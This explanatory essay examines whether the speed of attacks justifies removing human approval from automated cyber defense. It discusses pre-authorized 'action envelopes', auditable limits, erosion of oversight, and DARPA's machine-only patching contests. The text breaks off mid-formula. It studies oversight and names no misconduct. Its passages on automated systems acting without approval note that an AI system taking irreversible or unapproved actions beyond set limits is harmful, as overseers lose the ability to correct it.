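# Machine-speed cyber defense and what it shows about speed pressure on human oversight

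## What automated cyber defense does and where a person can approve it

Cyber defense is the work of keeping intruders out of computer systems, noticing those who get in and limiting what they can do there. Software does much of this work, and some of it makes autonomous responses, which are actions that the software chooses and carries out without a person's approval. For example, an antivirus program may delete an infected file without first getting the owner's permission. Newer products can go further by disabling an employee's account or cutting a computer off from its network. The argument for letting them do so is that an attack may be over before a person has approved a response.

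A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or trick that uses it, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Many intrusions need no vulnerability, because an employee can let the attacker in by running a malicious program. Larger organizations have a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches their systems and responds to alerts. Its basic tool is endpoint detection and response (EDR), a program on each laptop and server that records activity, raises an alert when the activity looks like an attack, and can carry out commands such as stopping a program.

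Alerts are often wrong. A false positive is an alert with no attack behind it, and precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are real attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance that the agency wrote with counterparts abroad, describes what a flood of false positives does to a team: staff develop "alert fatigue" and miss real incidents or reach them late. The guidance also covers software that responds by playbook, a scripted sequence of responses to a given kind of event. Its warning is that badly configured software may take normal behavior for an attack and isolate a healthy machine. (The word has another sense. The playbooks in CISA's *Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks*, from the US cybersecurity agency, are written procedures for staff to follow.)

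### An intrusion and the steps against it

A 2025 intrusion into Nevada's state government followed the usual stages. On 14 May, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*, a state employee downloaded a doctored copy of a system administration tool that IT staff often use. It installed a backdoor, a hidden way in for the attacker. By August the attacker had set up encrypted tunnels and was moving across the state's systems with remote desktop, the ordinary feature for operating one computer from another. The attacker then deployed ransomware, software that encrypts an organization's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Meny (2025), in *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, wrote for the governor's office that the state paid no ransom and took 28 days to recover.

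Microsoft, which sells the Defender security products, describes much the same sequence as a general pattern: an intruder gets in, gains higher privileges, moves through the network, then steals information or deploys ransomware. Security teams measure breakout time, which runs from the intruder's first access to the first move to another machine, and dwell time, which is how long the intruder is present before anyone detects it. In Nevada, dwell time was about three months.

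The defender has to detect the intrusion, investigate it, decide on a response, contain the intruder and repair the damage. In Nevada, the defender could have detected the intrusion on 14 May if a program on the employee's computer had raised an alert about the backdoor. Someone would then have had to investigate, and the alert might well have looked like a false positive, because IT staff run administration tools all day. Containment means cutting off a device or account to stop the intrusion from spreading. In May that probably meant one computer and one account, but by August it meant every machine the attacker had reached. Repair covers removing the backdoor, changing passwords, restoring files from backups and patching whatever the attacker exploited.

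Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) sort the same work under the headings Detect, Respond and Recover in the US standards agency's guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They suggest that organizations consider letting software do some of the containment, such as quarantining malware or moving an infected computer to a separate network. They also recommend that staff remain able to choose and perform containment by hand. Some teams deliberately delay containment and steer an intruder into a decoy environment to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous because the attacker may break into other systems in the meantime.

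Hardly anyone objects to automating detection, since no team could read the logs of a thousand computers. The argument is about deciding and containing.

### What a wrong action costs

The harm done by an autonomous response to a false positive depends on the action. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) calls this harm "regret" and sorts responses by benefit and by regret. Blocking malware and locking an account after repeated failed logins have high benefit and low regret, and automating them is accepted practice. Deploying patches has high benefit but also high regret, and the laboratory recommends human oversight for it. The laboratory also finds it inconsistent that many organizations require their own staff to approve a response, yet let their antivirus vendor take the same action with no insight into how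 the vendor's software reached its decision.

Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators*, a paper from the same laboratory, defines a low-regret action more precisely as one that is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations whether or not the intelligence behind it is correct. For example, if nobody in the organization has ever connected to an internet address on a warning list, blocking it does almost no harm even when the list is wrong, so an analyst gains little by checking first. In the laboratory's pilot work, up to 99% of incoming warnings passed this test after false positives were removed. Frick adds that designers should make each automatic block easy to undo, in case someone later needs the address.

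From the cheapest mistake to the most expensive, seven common actions rank roughly as follows.

| Action | Cost if there was no attack | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a file | One program does not run | Lift the block |
| Quarantining an email | A message arrives late | Release the message |
| Disabling an account | One person cannot log in | Re-enable the account |
| Isolating a laptop | One person is offline | Release it from the console, occasionally by hand |
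| Isolating a server | Everyone who relies on the server loses it | Release it; the lost hours stay lost |
| Patching live software | A service may break for all its users | Remove the patch, if the system allows it, and repair what broke |
| Striking back at the attacker's machines | Damage to a stranger's systems, retaliation, legal liability | No reliable way |

The order assumes one action against one target. Blocking a file on one laptop causes little disruption, but blocking it across the company is very disruptive if every computer needs that file to start.

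Isolating a server can disrupt more than isolating a laptop. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, part of the manual for Defender, warns that isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V cuts off every virtual machine on it, and one physical server may host many of these simulated computers. For machines that a network cannot do without, such as the domain controllers that check everyone's login, Defender can block only certain ports and directions of traffic, so the machine keeps working. An isolated device, including a laptop, may fail to recover its connection where web traffic passes through a proxy server. Microsoft supplies a script for forcing the release from isolation of a device that has stopped responding.

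Striking back is the only action in the table that takes place on someone else's network. According to Lawfare, organizations lawfully monitor and block traffic on their own systems, while "hacking back" typically means acting on another party's. Aspen Digital's *So you want to hack back* lists risks including damage to connected systems that played no role in the attack and a cycle of retaliation. The main US computer crime law is generally read as forbidding private parties from hacking back at all.

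Two governments have recently moved to allow hacking into attackers' systems, and both kept officials in charge. President Trump signed a memorandum on 12 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). It orders a program that would let vetted companies hack foreign criminal networks under government control, though ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* reported that the program had not publicly started. In Japan, the police and the Self-Defense Forces have been able since 1 October 2026 to break into attacking servers and disable them before damage occurs, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). The law behind these powers provides for an independent panel to give prior approval, according to Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber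 actions*.

### Where a person can stand

Suppose EDR software raises an alert about one employee's laptop, and the obvious response is to isolate it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. An analyst reads the alert, opens the laptop's page in the console, selects "Isolate device", types a comment and confirms. Until then, the laptop stays online and the attacker still has access to it. Software can also prepare an action and leave only the approval to a person. Defender offers this for removing malicious files. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, a proposed action that nobody answers lapses after seven days and counts as rejected.

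With a human on the loop, the software isolates the laptop without waiting for approval, and a person watches and can release it. In August 2026, Microsoft published a timeline of one such case at its customer QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. A user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows utility to fetch more code from the attacker. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender took the next 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and select a response. It began the isolation at 09:25:16 and completed it at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alert. Nobody at QNET did anything in that time. The analyst who picked up the incident found the computer already offline, with a record of each step and the option of releasing it.

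Microsoft is describing its own product here, and its suggestion that a human delay might have let the attacker steal credentials is a guess. An analyst who was already looking at the screen and trusted the alert could also have isolated the machine in about two minutes. The software removed the wait for somebody to look, which in a small team can easily be most of the delay.

People can also approve a response before any attack by setting limits within which the software acts at once. This is called a pre-authorized response. For a laptop, the limits cover which machines the software may isolate, how confident it must be, and how long the isolation lasts. The feature that acted at QNET covers only workstations, and each isolation ends automatically after a set time. It also requires a high-confidence verdict, at a threshold that Microsoft says it maintains at 99% precision. If that figure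 is accurate, about one in every hundred isolations is a mistake. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses.

Customers can exclude a group of devices from automatic containment, though Microsoft advises this only for a limited number. At the automation level named "semi", people approve some or all file removals, but Defender can still contain devices without approval.

In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (2020), Booker and Musman of the US nonprofit MITRE take the idea of advance limits further. They write that some attacks are far too fast for a human in the loop, and sometimes for one on the loop. In their design, people state beforehand how they weigh risks, costs and benefits, and the software applies those preferences to each case. People therefore approve a policy rather than individual isolations.

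Watching and setting limits usually go together, and some writers do not separate them. IACD, a US government effort to speed up cyber defense, uses "on the loop" for a role of planning and approving responses. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because an administrator who set the limits last year and is asleep tonight approved the policy but cannot stop the system from isolating a machine.

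The protection lost when a person leaves the loop depends on the action. If the software isolates a healthy laptop at three in the morning, an analyst can release it at eight, and the employee may never notice. If it isolates a healthy server, the damage grows until someone steps in, so it matters a great deal whether anyone is actually watching. If it strikes someone else's machine, a person on the loop can at best prevent the next strike.

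### Why cyber defense is a middle case

Speed pressure is the incentive to remove human review because a rival or attacker may act first. Cyber defense is a useful place to study it because it sits between the battlefield and commercial competition. Defenders face a live adversary who adapts and gains from every delay, as in war. But the tools' buyers and operators are mostly firms, as in commerce, and a firm that isolates its own server by mistake pays for the outage. The institutions also overlap. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran *CGC*, a 2016 tournament for software that finds and patches flaws at machine speed, meaning in seconds or less, faster than a person can read an alert and decide. It justified the tournament by pointing to both household appliances and major military platforms. The National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security sponsored IACD, which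 builds on products that any company can buy. If speed pressure weakens human oversight outside weapons, it should do so here. The question is whether it does remove human approval in cyber defense, and for which actions.

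## The argument that fast attacks leave no time for human approval

The case for removing human approval from cyber defense has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks run at machine speed.
2. They do their harm before a person can decide on a response.
3. Software can decide well enough without that person.
4. A defender who keeps human approval therefore loses.

The worry about speed is older than the current generation of AI. After the Code-Red outbreaks of 2001 infected hundreds of thousands of machines, *Internet Quarantine* (2003), by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, studied what it would take to contain worms, programs that spread by themselves. Today much of the argument comes from companies that sell security products. Palo Alto Networks argues in *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* that human teams racing to fix flaws before attackers use them "will always lose" against an autonomous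 agent. In an op-ed for CyberScoop, the chief executive of Owl Cyber Defense called for "removing humans from the tactical security loop".

Two essays from 2026, both for readers in defense and intelligence, give the argument at greater length. One appeared in The Cipher Brief, which publishes opinion pieces by national security professionals. The essayist writes from a US defense perspective and thinks the companies building autonomous defense systems are doing "essential work". The essayist argues that AI can cut the time for gathering and interpreting information almost to nothing but cannot speed up a human decision, so an adversary who lets software decide is faster by orders of magnitude.

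In the essayist's example, defensive software finds a flaw, writes a patch and sends it to a person for review, while the attacker's AI builds an exploit for the same flaw within minutes. The evidence is the time between a vulnerability's public disclosure and its first exploit, which is under a day in 2026, according to one industry tracker.

That evidence is more relevant to patching than to containment, because it shows how quickly a defender needs to patch, not how long an intruder already inside a network needs to reach something valuable. And the Johns Hopkins laboratory recommended human oversight for patching. The essayist also concedes that nobody has yet gathered the evidence that would justify trusting most of the autonomous capabilities now in use or under consideration, so the premise that software decides well enough is unsupported.

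The other essay, *The Intent Architect* (2026), took second place in a writing contest run by AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and electronics. Its author, technology journalist David D. Geer, writes that most SOCs still make a person approve a critical response such as isolating a server, and that against an autonomous attacker "that 20-minute approval window is an eternity". He gives no source for the 20 minutes. In his scenario, an attacker's AI finds a flaw in a cloud service and starts moving between machines within seconds. An overworked analyst takes 20 minutes to assess the alert, and by then the data is gone.

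Geer's remedy is to authorize the response in advance. A commander tells the software to keep core services running 99.9% of the time and to isolate at once any machine that shows unauthorized movement through the network. These orders can conflict. An uptime of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of outage a month, so if the software wrongly isolates a core server for an hour, it has followed the isolation order but broken the uptime target. Geer models this arrangement on the US Air Force's Project VENOM, in which F-16 fighters fly themselves while a pilot on board can start and stop the algorithms. But unlike the pilot, the commander in Geer's cyber scenario reviews the software's work after the fact and so isn't on the loop.

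### How much of the delay is approval

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, put the timing condition into a short formula:

P > D + R

P is how long a protection holds off the attacker, D is the time to detect the attack, and R is the time to react. Schwartau illustrates these times with a jewelry store robbery. An alarm detects the break-in after about a second. The police need 20 seconds to analyze the call, another 20 to send a car, and one to four minutes to drive there. The robbers plan on a reaction time of two minutes. If the window offers no protection, they have 121 seconds before the police arrive, so the glass must withstand more than 121 seconds of hammering for the police to get there first.

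In a computer network, the reaction consists of a decision and an action, so the defense works only if

detection + decision + action < the time the attack needs to do harm.

Removing human approval shortens only the decision step of a defense. Suppose that detection takes five minutes and isolating a machine takes ten seconds. A person decides in Geer's 20 minutes, and software decides in two, which is about what Defender needed at QNET. The defense then takes about 25 minutes with approval and about seven without it. Either is too slow for an attack that does its harm in three minutes and fast enough for one that needs two hours. Approval changes the outcome only for attacks that need between seven and 25 minutes, and the number of real attacks in that range would have to be measured.

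The Nevada intrusion, with its dwell time of three months, lies far outside it, since an autonomous response cannot begin before detection.

The 20 minutes aren't fixed either. In Geer's scenario, the analyst spends them on triage, the sorting and first investigation of alerts, while many other alerts are coming in. A company can shorten this by staffing the night shift, ranking alerts better, or having software prepare the action so that the analyst only has to confirm it. The analyst also uses some of the remaining time to gather information. An analyst who phones the server's owner may learn that the suspicious activity is a planned migration. Software that skips the call acts faster but without that information.

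### When acting at once pays

Acting quickly on a false alarm also does damage. Compare isolating a machine immediately with waiting for a reviewer who is always right. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, L the extra loss from waiting and C the cost of a wrongful action. If the alarm is real, acting at once saves L. If it is false, acting at once costs C, which the reviewer would have prevented. Acting at once therefore pays when

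p × L > (1 − p) × C.

Microsoft gives a precision of 99% for automatic isolation of workstations, so p = 0.99. The dollar figures here are purely illustrative. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, L need only exceed about $2, as it would in almost any real attack. If wrongly stopping a production line costs $1 million, L must exceed about $10,100. Plenty of attacks on a factory would do that much extra damage in twenty minutes, so acting at once can be justified under the formula even there. But the $10,100 threshold assumes that alarms about the production line are also 99% precise, and Microsoft's figure is for workstations. At 90% precision, L would have to exceed about $111,000.

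L is the damage added by waiting for approval, not the total damage from the attack. Ransomware that would cost a company $5 million has an L close to zero if it won't start for two hours and the analyst answers in twenty minutes. L is also close to zero if the files are already encrypted. It is large only when the harm would happen during the approval delay, so the cost condition depends on the timing condition.

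Software can also briefly delay its response without human involvement. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it uses a mathematical model to derive the best length of time to wait before acting. A second, independent sign of an attack raises p, and software may be able to collect one within seconds.

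The formula assumes a perfect reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that overseers need. Theirs is a position paper about AI agents in general, but the assumption is clearly too generous for a tired analyst as well. Suppose the reviewer dismisses a fraction m of real attacks, each at a loss of M, and wrongly approves a fraction b of the responses to false alarms. Acting at once now pays when

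p × [(1 − m) × L + m × M] > (1 − p) × (1 − b) × C.

Either kind of mistake strengthens the case for acting at once, as long as a dismissed attack costs more than a delayed response. In the production line example with p = 0.99, a reviewer might stop 60% of the wrongful shutdowns but dismiss 2% of the real attacks, at a cost of $500,000 per dismissed attack. Per alarm, the reviewer would save the company an average of $6,000 in wrongful shutdowns and cost it $9,900 in missed attacks, before counting any delay, so the company would be better off without that reviewer. A reviewer who approves everything adds only delay, which is the Cipher Brief essayist's main complaint about human approval in its present form.

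With p = 0.01, the result reverses. The same reviewer saves $594,000 per alarm and costs $100 in missed attacks. The result therefore depends heavily on how many alarms are real.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's systems record one million harmless events and ten real attacks. If the detector catches all ten attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events, it raises 1,000 false alarms. Ten of the 1,010 alarms are real, a precision of about 1%.

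*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) does this calculation for a small site with a few dozen users, one million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Catching a larger share of the attacks hardly helped, because the share of real alarms depended mostly on the false-alarm rate. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to check alarms carefully when most are false, even though careful review is very valuable then.

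The table gives the smallest extra loss from waiting that justifies acting at once. It uses the same illustrative costs and assumes the reviewer is always right.

| Precision of the alarm | Laptop (C = $200) | Production line (C = $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $2 | $10,100 |
| 50% | $200 | $1 million |
| 1% | $19,800 | $99 million |

In the example with ten attacks, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from one in 1,000 harmless events to about one in ten million to raise its precision from 1% to 99%. A vendor can get closer to 99% by letting the software act only on the clearest alarms and leaving the rest to an analyst or to nobody. So the premise that software can decide well enough may hold only for the clearest alarms.

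Geer more or less accepts this argument. He would have software handle the 90% of threats that follow known patterns and keep people for the 10% that suggest a sophisticated adversary, even though those are the attacks for which human approval is supposed to be far too slow.

A defense whose precision was measured last year may also be less precise against an attacker who knows how it works. If a company's software isolates any server that shows certain signs, an attacker can take a server offline by faking them. Geer says attackers might send false traffic to distract defensive AI, but that a human commander may sense the trick. Yet his commander would see a one-line summary that the software isolated a server with 98% confidence. The commander can't check that figure at a glance, and a confidence score is not a measure of precision unless someone has tested it against real outcomes.

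Product labels are a poor guide to how well software makes decisions. A commentator in SecurityWeek is "extremely skeptical" of the many sales pitches for autonomous defense. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) gives an example from the attacking side. The company XBOW advertised its vulnerability-finding system as needing no human input, although its own security team reviewed the system's reports before submitting them. Such systems have improved a great deal since 2025, but a buyer who believes the label may still remove human checks that the vendor itself relied on.

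### Hutchins on automation and prevention

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks attacks too fast for humans are nothing new. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins (2026) recalls that the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day in 1988. In 2003, SQL Slammer doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. Large language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". He adds that most criminals haven't taken up generative AI, because they can buy better tools from other criminals. He thinks vendors are exploiting a fear of AI attacks, and that preventive measures that need no AI can stop even the fastest attacks.

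The speed argument was already sound for worms in 2003, when the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds and nobody could have approved each block by hand. But the history of machine-speed attacks undermines the sales pitch that defenders who keep human approval must lose. Such attacks have existed since 1988, yet by Geer's own account most SOCs still require approval for critical responses, and they can't all have been losing for decades.

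Hutchins's examples are also mostly about malware spreading between machines. A worm repeats the same few steps on every machine, whereas the intruder in Nevada explored the network over several months. The Modern War Institute describes a more recent intrusion in which AI did the reconnaissance, found and exploited vulnerabilities, and collected passwords, while people stepped in at only a few points. One such case is compatible with Hutchins's claim about most criminals, but if such cases became common, attackers would be moving at machine speed through the stages that have given defenders time to think.

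Prevention is the stronger half of his reply. It increases P in Schwartau's formula. A worm can't infect a machine that lacks the flaw it exploits, however fast it spreads, so the defender doesn't have to react quickly. The defender also doesn't have to isolate any machines, which removes the risk of isolating some by mistake.

But prevention can't stop every attack. No patch would have stopped the Nevada employee from installing the doctored tool. The state could have barred staff from installing unapproved software, but that would have made work harder for people who need such tools every day. Patches also have to be installed before attackers exploit the flaws, and people test and approve each change, which causes the delay that the Cipher Brief essayist wants to remove. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation, recommends quicker responses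 as well as better software and more resilient systems. Prevention reduces the number of attacks that need a quick response, but someone still has to decide who approves the response to the rest.

### Moving approval to before the attack

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, accepts that some responses can't wait for a person, such as slowing down a burst of logins with stolen passwords, diverting a flood of junk traffic, or quarantining a computer that is sending data out. Ghanem thinks requiring approval for each of these would be only for show, and that organizations would soon drop the requirement. Instead, an accountable person would authorize a set of responses in advance, which Ghanem calls an "action envelope". An action qualifies if the organization can undo it before the damage becomes intolerable. People audit these actions afterwards, and anything outside the envelope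 waits for approval.

Ghanem assigns actions by five criteria:

- how much harm a wrong action does
- how quickly someone can undo it
- whether the time available is shorter than a competent review
- whether something independent of the acting software can check the result
- whether an attacker can manipulate the inputs

Software may sort and rank alerts without supervision, because that changes nothing on the network. It may block an internet address if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a production server only if the organization has a tested, automatic way to restore it; otherwise a person must approve each isolation. A person must also approve putting a software-written patch into live use unless there are automated tests and an automatic way to undo the change. People always decide whether to change the envelope, retrain a detection model or switch off a protection.

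The envelope limits C in the cost condition. If an isolation ends automatically after an hour, a mistaken one disconnects the machine for at most an hour. This works well for a laptop, but for a server the organization has to judge how long an outage it can tolerate. The envelope also needs to limit how many machines can be isolated, because a faulty detection rule that isolates 10,000 laptops in a minute shuts down the company.

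Ghanem would not let software take any action that is both urgent and impossible to undo. This concedes something to the speed argument, because a defender who follows the rule will fail to stop some attacks that a less cautious defender might have stopped. The Cipher Brief essayist also wants to treat reversible and irreversible actions differently, and Geer's pre-authorized orders are likewise an envelope of actions approved in advance. Geer and Ghanem still disagree about what the envelope should include. Geer wants commanders to be able to deploy patches instantly when a mission is under threat, while Ghanem wants the patches tested first and a way to undo them.

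Ghanem also predicts that when there are many alerts, auditing a sample of the software's actions will catch more mistakes than having people approve every action beforehand. The prediction would be wrong if approvers caught as many errors at high volume as at low volume. Psychological research on people who monitor reliable machines makes the prediction plausible, but Ghanem reports no experiment.

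A weakness of the proposal is that speed pressure also pushes organizations to widen the envelope. An organization that would have dropped approval because it was too slow can instead widen the envelope a little after every near miss, until it includes the servers. Ghanem would record who authorized each expansion, which makes the gradual widening visible and gives people a reason to hesitate but doesn't prevent it.

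### Turning limits into something an auditor can check

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes how an organization could write such limits down and prove that it kept to them. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain from the regulation of self-driving cars, where the term means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. The paper's version has four dimensions: which systems the software may touch, when, how sensitive the data is, and which responses it may use. In the paper's example, the software may isolate test machines by itself but needs approval from two people to touch the accounts that control live systems. During maintenance, it can only give advice. It is never allowed to revoke every password in the organization.

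Kang and colleagues also quantify human presence as an "intervention probability", the chance that a qualified person can override the software within a set time, given what the software is doing and when. An organization would estimate it from records of how fast staff responded, whether the override worked and who was on call. For example, if the night staff stopped a test action in time in six of twenty drills, the estimate for nights would be 30%, even if the organization's policy requires human oversight.

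Four engineering requirements follow, and an auditor can test each of them.

| Requirement | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| A log that the software cannot rewrite | After an incident, at least 95% of the required records exist |
| A person who can really intervene | 95% of overrides happen within the time limit, and two people approve the actions with the greatest impact |
| A rehearsed way to undo each reversible action | Staff have practiced it, and recovery finishes on time |
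| A safe way to halt the software | An operator can halt it through two independent channels, and halting reduces its privileges |

If a rehearsal fails, the software loses its authority to act until a new test succeeds. Each organization can change the default thresholds, so a careless one could set them low.

The researchers tried the scheme on two invented failures. In one, the software detects files being renamed in bulk on an important server, classifies this as ransomware and isolates the machine, cutting off a service that customers use. The renaming was part of an approved migration. The log, override and rollback pass the audit. The fault is that nobody had entered the migration in the limits, so the software acted when it should only have advised. In the other, computer clocks drift during maintenance and employees' one-time login codes stop working. The software classifies the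 failed logins as an attack, locks everyone out and alerts a person only afterwards. That case fails the audit on the limits and on human intervention.

Kang and colleagues reasoned through both cases but did not test the scheme in a working SOC. The server case still points to a problem for any advance approval. In that case, people were able to intervene and the undo worked, but customers lost the service because the people who set the limits did not know what the server's operators had planned for that day.

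### Whether advance approval is oversight

Researchers disagree about what counts as human oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control from oversight and count limits set in advance as control. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork with AI agents in a biology laboratory, counts setting such limits as one of three oversight practices, which it calls "steering". The other two are monitoring during the work and auditing afterwards, and the researchers consider all three necessary. Mayoral-Vilches uses the broadest definition, under which a person who reviews the results later and can veto them is still in the loop. By that standard, the analyst at QNET, who found the laptop already isolated, was in the loop, and the term no longer distinguishes asking a person for approval first from telling them afterwards.

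A more useful test is what the person can still change. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes a UK parliamentary committee's finding that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough for meaningful involvement, and adds that the reviewer needs both permission and practical power to act in the time available. No one can meet that condition for an isolation that happens two minutes after an alert at three in the morning. A person who is awake and knows how to release the machine can meet it for that decision, and reviewers can meet it for the limits themselves because they have weeks to review them.

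The danger is that nobody uses those weeks. *Losing the Loop*, from the US military research institute INSS, describes systems that act independently within limits authorized beforehand. It warns that people may come to defer to a system that seems reliable, and that responsibility may spread across everyone who designed, approved and operated it. In a company, the vendor sets the confidence threshold, an administrator switches the feature on, and an analyst deals with the result, so each can blame another.

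People who approve actions in advance are therefore overseeing a rule. They continue to oversee it only while someone compares the rule with what the software has done under it and has the power to narrow the rule. That person has to read the log of isolations, find out which were mistakes, and check that the limits still match the network.

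## What contests between machines have shown

Advance approval is only useful if software can then do the defender's work without people. DARPA has tested this in two contests that banned human help. Its Cyber Grand Challenge held its final on 4 August 2016, and its AI Cyber Challenge held its final in August 2025. The entrants in both were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find software flaws, prove they exist and patch them. The Johns Hopkins laboratory recommended human oversight for patching, so the contests removed people from one of the harder cases.

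### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) says the aim was to create software that repairs flaws before attackers can exploit them. The agency cited estimates that finding and patching a flaw takes ten months on average. Mike Walker, who ran the program, said the final gave "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible".

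More than 100 teams registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge. In a 2015 qualifying round, each system had 24 hours to analyze 131 deliberately flawed programs. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the security company's system repaired 94 of the programs and still came ninth, two places short of the final. These are the seven finalists and their final scores.

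| System | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx, from the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | 262,036 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish, researchers at UC Santa Barbara | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red, of Arlington, Virginia | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu, of Berkeley, Syracuse and Lausanne | 247,534 |
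| Jima | CSDS, of Moscow, Idaho | 246,437 |
| Crspy | disekt, of Athens, Georgia | 236,248 |

The systems defended programs running on DECREE, a small operating system DARPA wrote for the contest, rather than ordinary computers. DECREE let a program do only seven things, such as send data, receive data and ask for memory. Programs couldn't store files. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* points out that this was safer, because a system built to attack DECREE programs would be useless if it escaped. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), Team Shellphish wrote that many of its members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time.

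Nobody could help the systems during the final. The seven machines stood on a stage in a Las Vegas ballroom with no network connection to the outside, and a robotic arm carried data out on discs.

Each system ran its own copy of the same programs as services for simulated users. The final had 96 rounds of at least five minutes each and used 82 programs, usually 15 at a time. In each round, a system could attack its rivals' copies, submit a patched version of its own, or filter the traffic that reached it. An attack took effect in the next round. A patch took the service offline for a round, and rivals could download the patched program and look for remaining flaws. Under these rules, a patch took at least five minutes to protect a service, although DARPA described the task as finding and patching flaws "within seconds".

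Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. For each program in each round, a system earned

points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked properly and quickly. A patch could slow it by up to 5% without penalty. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the system exploited. A perfect round therefore earned 400 points per program. A system that left a program alone earned 200, or 100 if a rival exploited it.

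### How Mayhem found and fixed a flaw

Mayhem received each program as a binary, the machine code that a processor runs, without the human-readable source code. It looked for flaws in two ways. The first, fuzzing, runs a program repeatedly on random or slightly altered inputs and keeps the inputs that crash it or reach new parts of the code. Fuzzing is quick but rarely finds inputs that meet exact conditions. Suppose a program reaches its flawed code only if three times a number in the input, plus 7, equals 1,000. A fuzzer that guesses among the four billion possible values of a 32-bit number will almost never try 331.

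Symbolic execution gets past such a condition by treating the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and solving for a value that satisfies it. This is slow because a large program has a vast number of possible paths, so Mayhem passed inputs back and forth between symbolic execution and fuzzing. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) writes that fuzzing made the final discovery of 67% of the flaws and symbolic execution of 33%, but that the fuzzer often started from a promising place that symbolic execution had reached. This is the maker's account, since Brumley heads ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem.

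To score, Mayhem had to turn a crash into a proof of vulnerability, a working attack of one of two kinds. The first kind made the program jump to an agreed address with an agreed value in the processor, which meant that the attacker could take control. The second read four bytes from a secret area of memory.

Mayhem defended a program by rewriting its binary. It could add general protections, which make many attacks harder even when no flaw is known, and a specific check where it had found a flaw. It generated tests from the original program and ran them on each patched version to see whether the patch had broken or slowed anything. Mayhem could then choose among several candidate patches or install none.

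In *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a ForAllSecure podcast, Vamosi interviewed the team's leader, Alex Rebert, about that last choice. The team tried to patch only where an attack was likely. If Mayhem found a flaw within two seconds, its rivals would probably find it too, so a patch made sense. A crash in a running service was a weaker sign of an attack, since the rival that caused it might not have a working exploit. The engineers wrote these rules before the final and could not change them once it had started, which made the rules a pre-authorized response.

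### Why acting fast could lose points

Patching had a price even when the patch was perfect. Take a program that no rival has yet exploited. If a system patches it immediately, it gives up one round's 200 points. If the system waits for an attack, it loses nothing on a program that nobody attacks. On a program that somebody does attack, it loses 100 points for each round in which the attack succeeds, and then 200 for the round offline. Let q be the chance that a rival exploits the program and d the number of rounds in which the attack succeeds before the service goes offline for patching. Leaving aside points for the system's own attacks, waiting is cheaper when

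q × (100d + 200) < 200.

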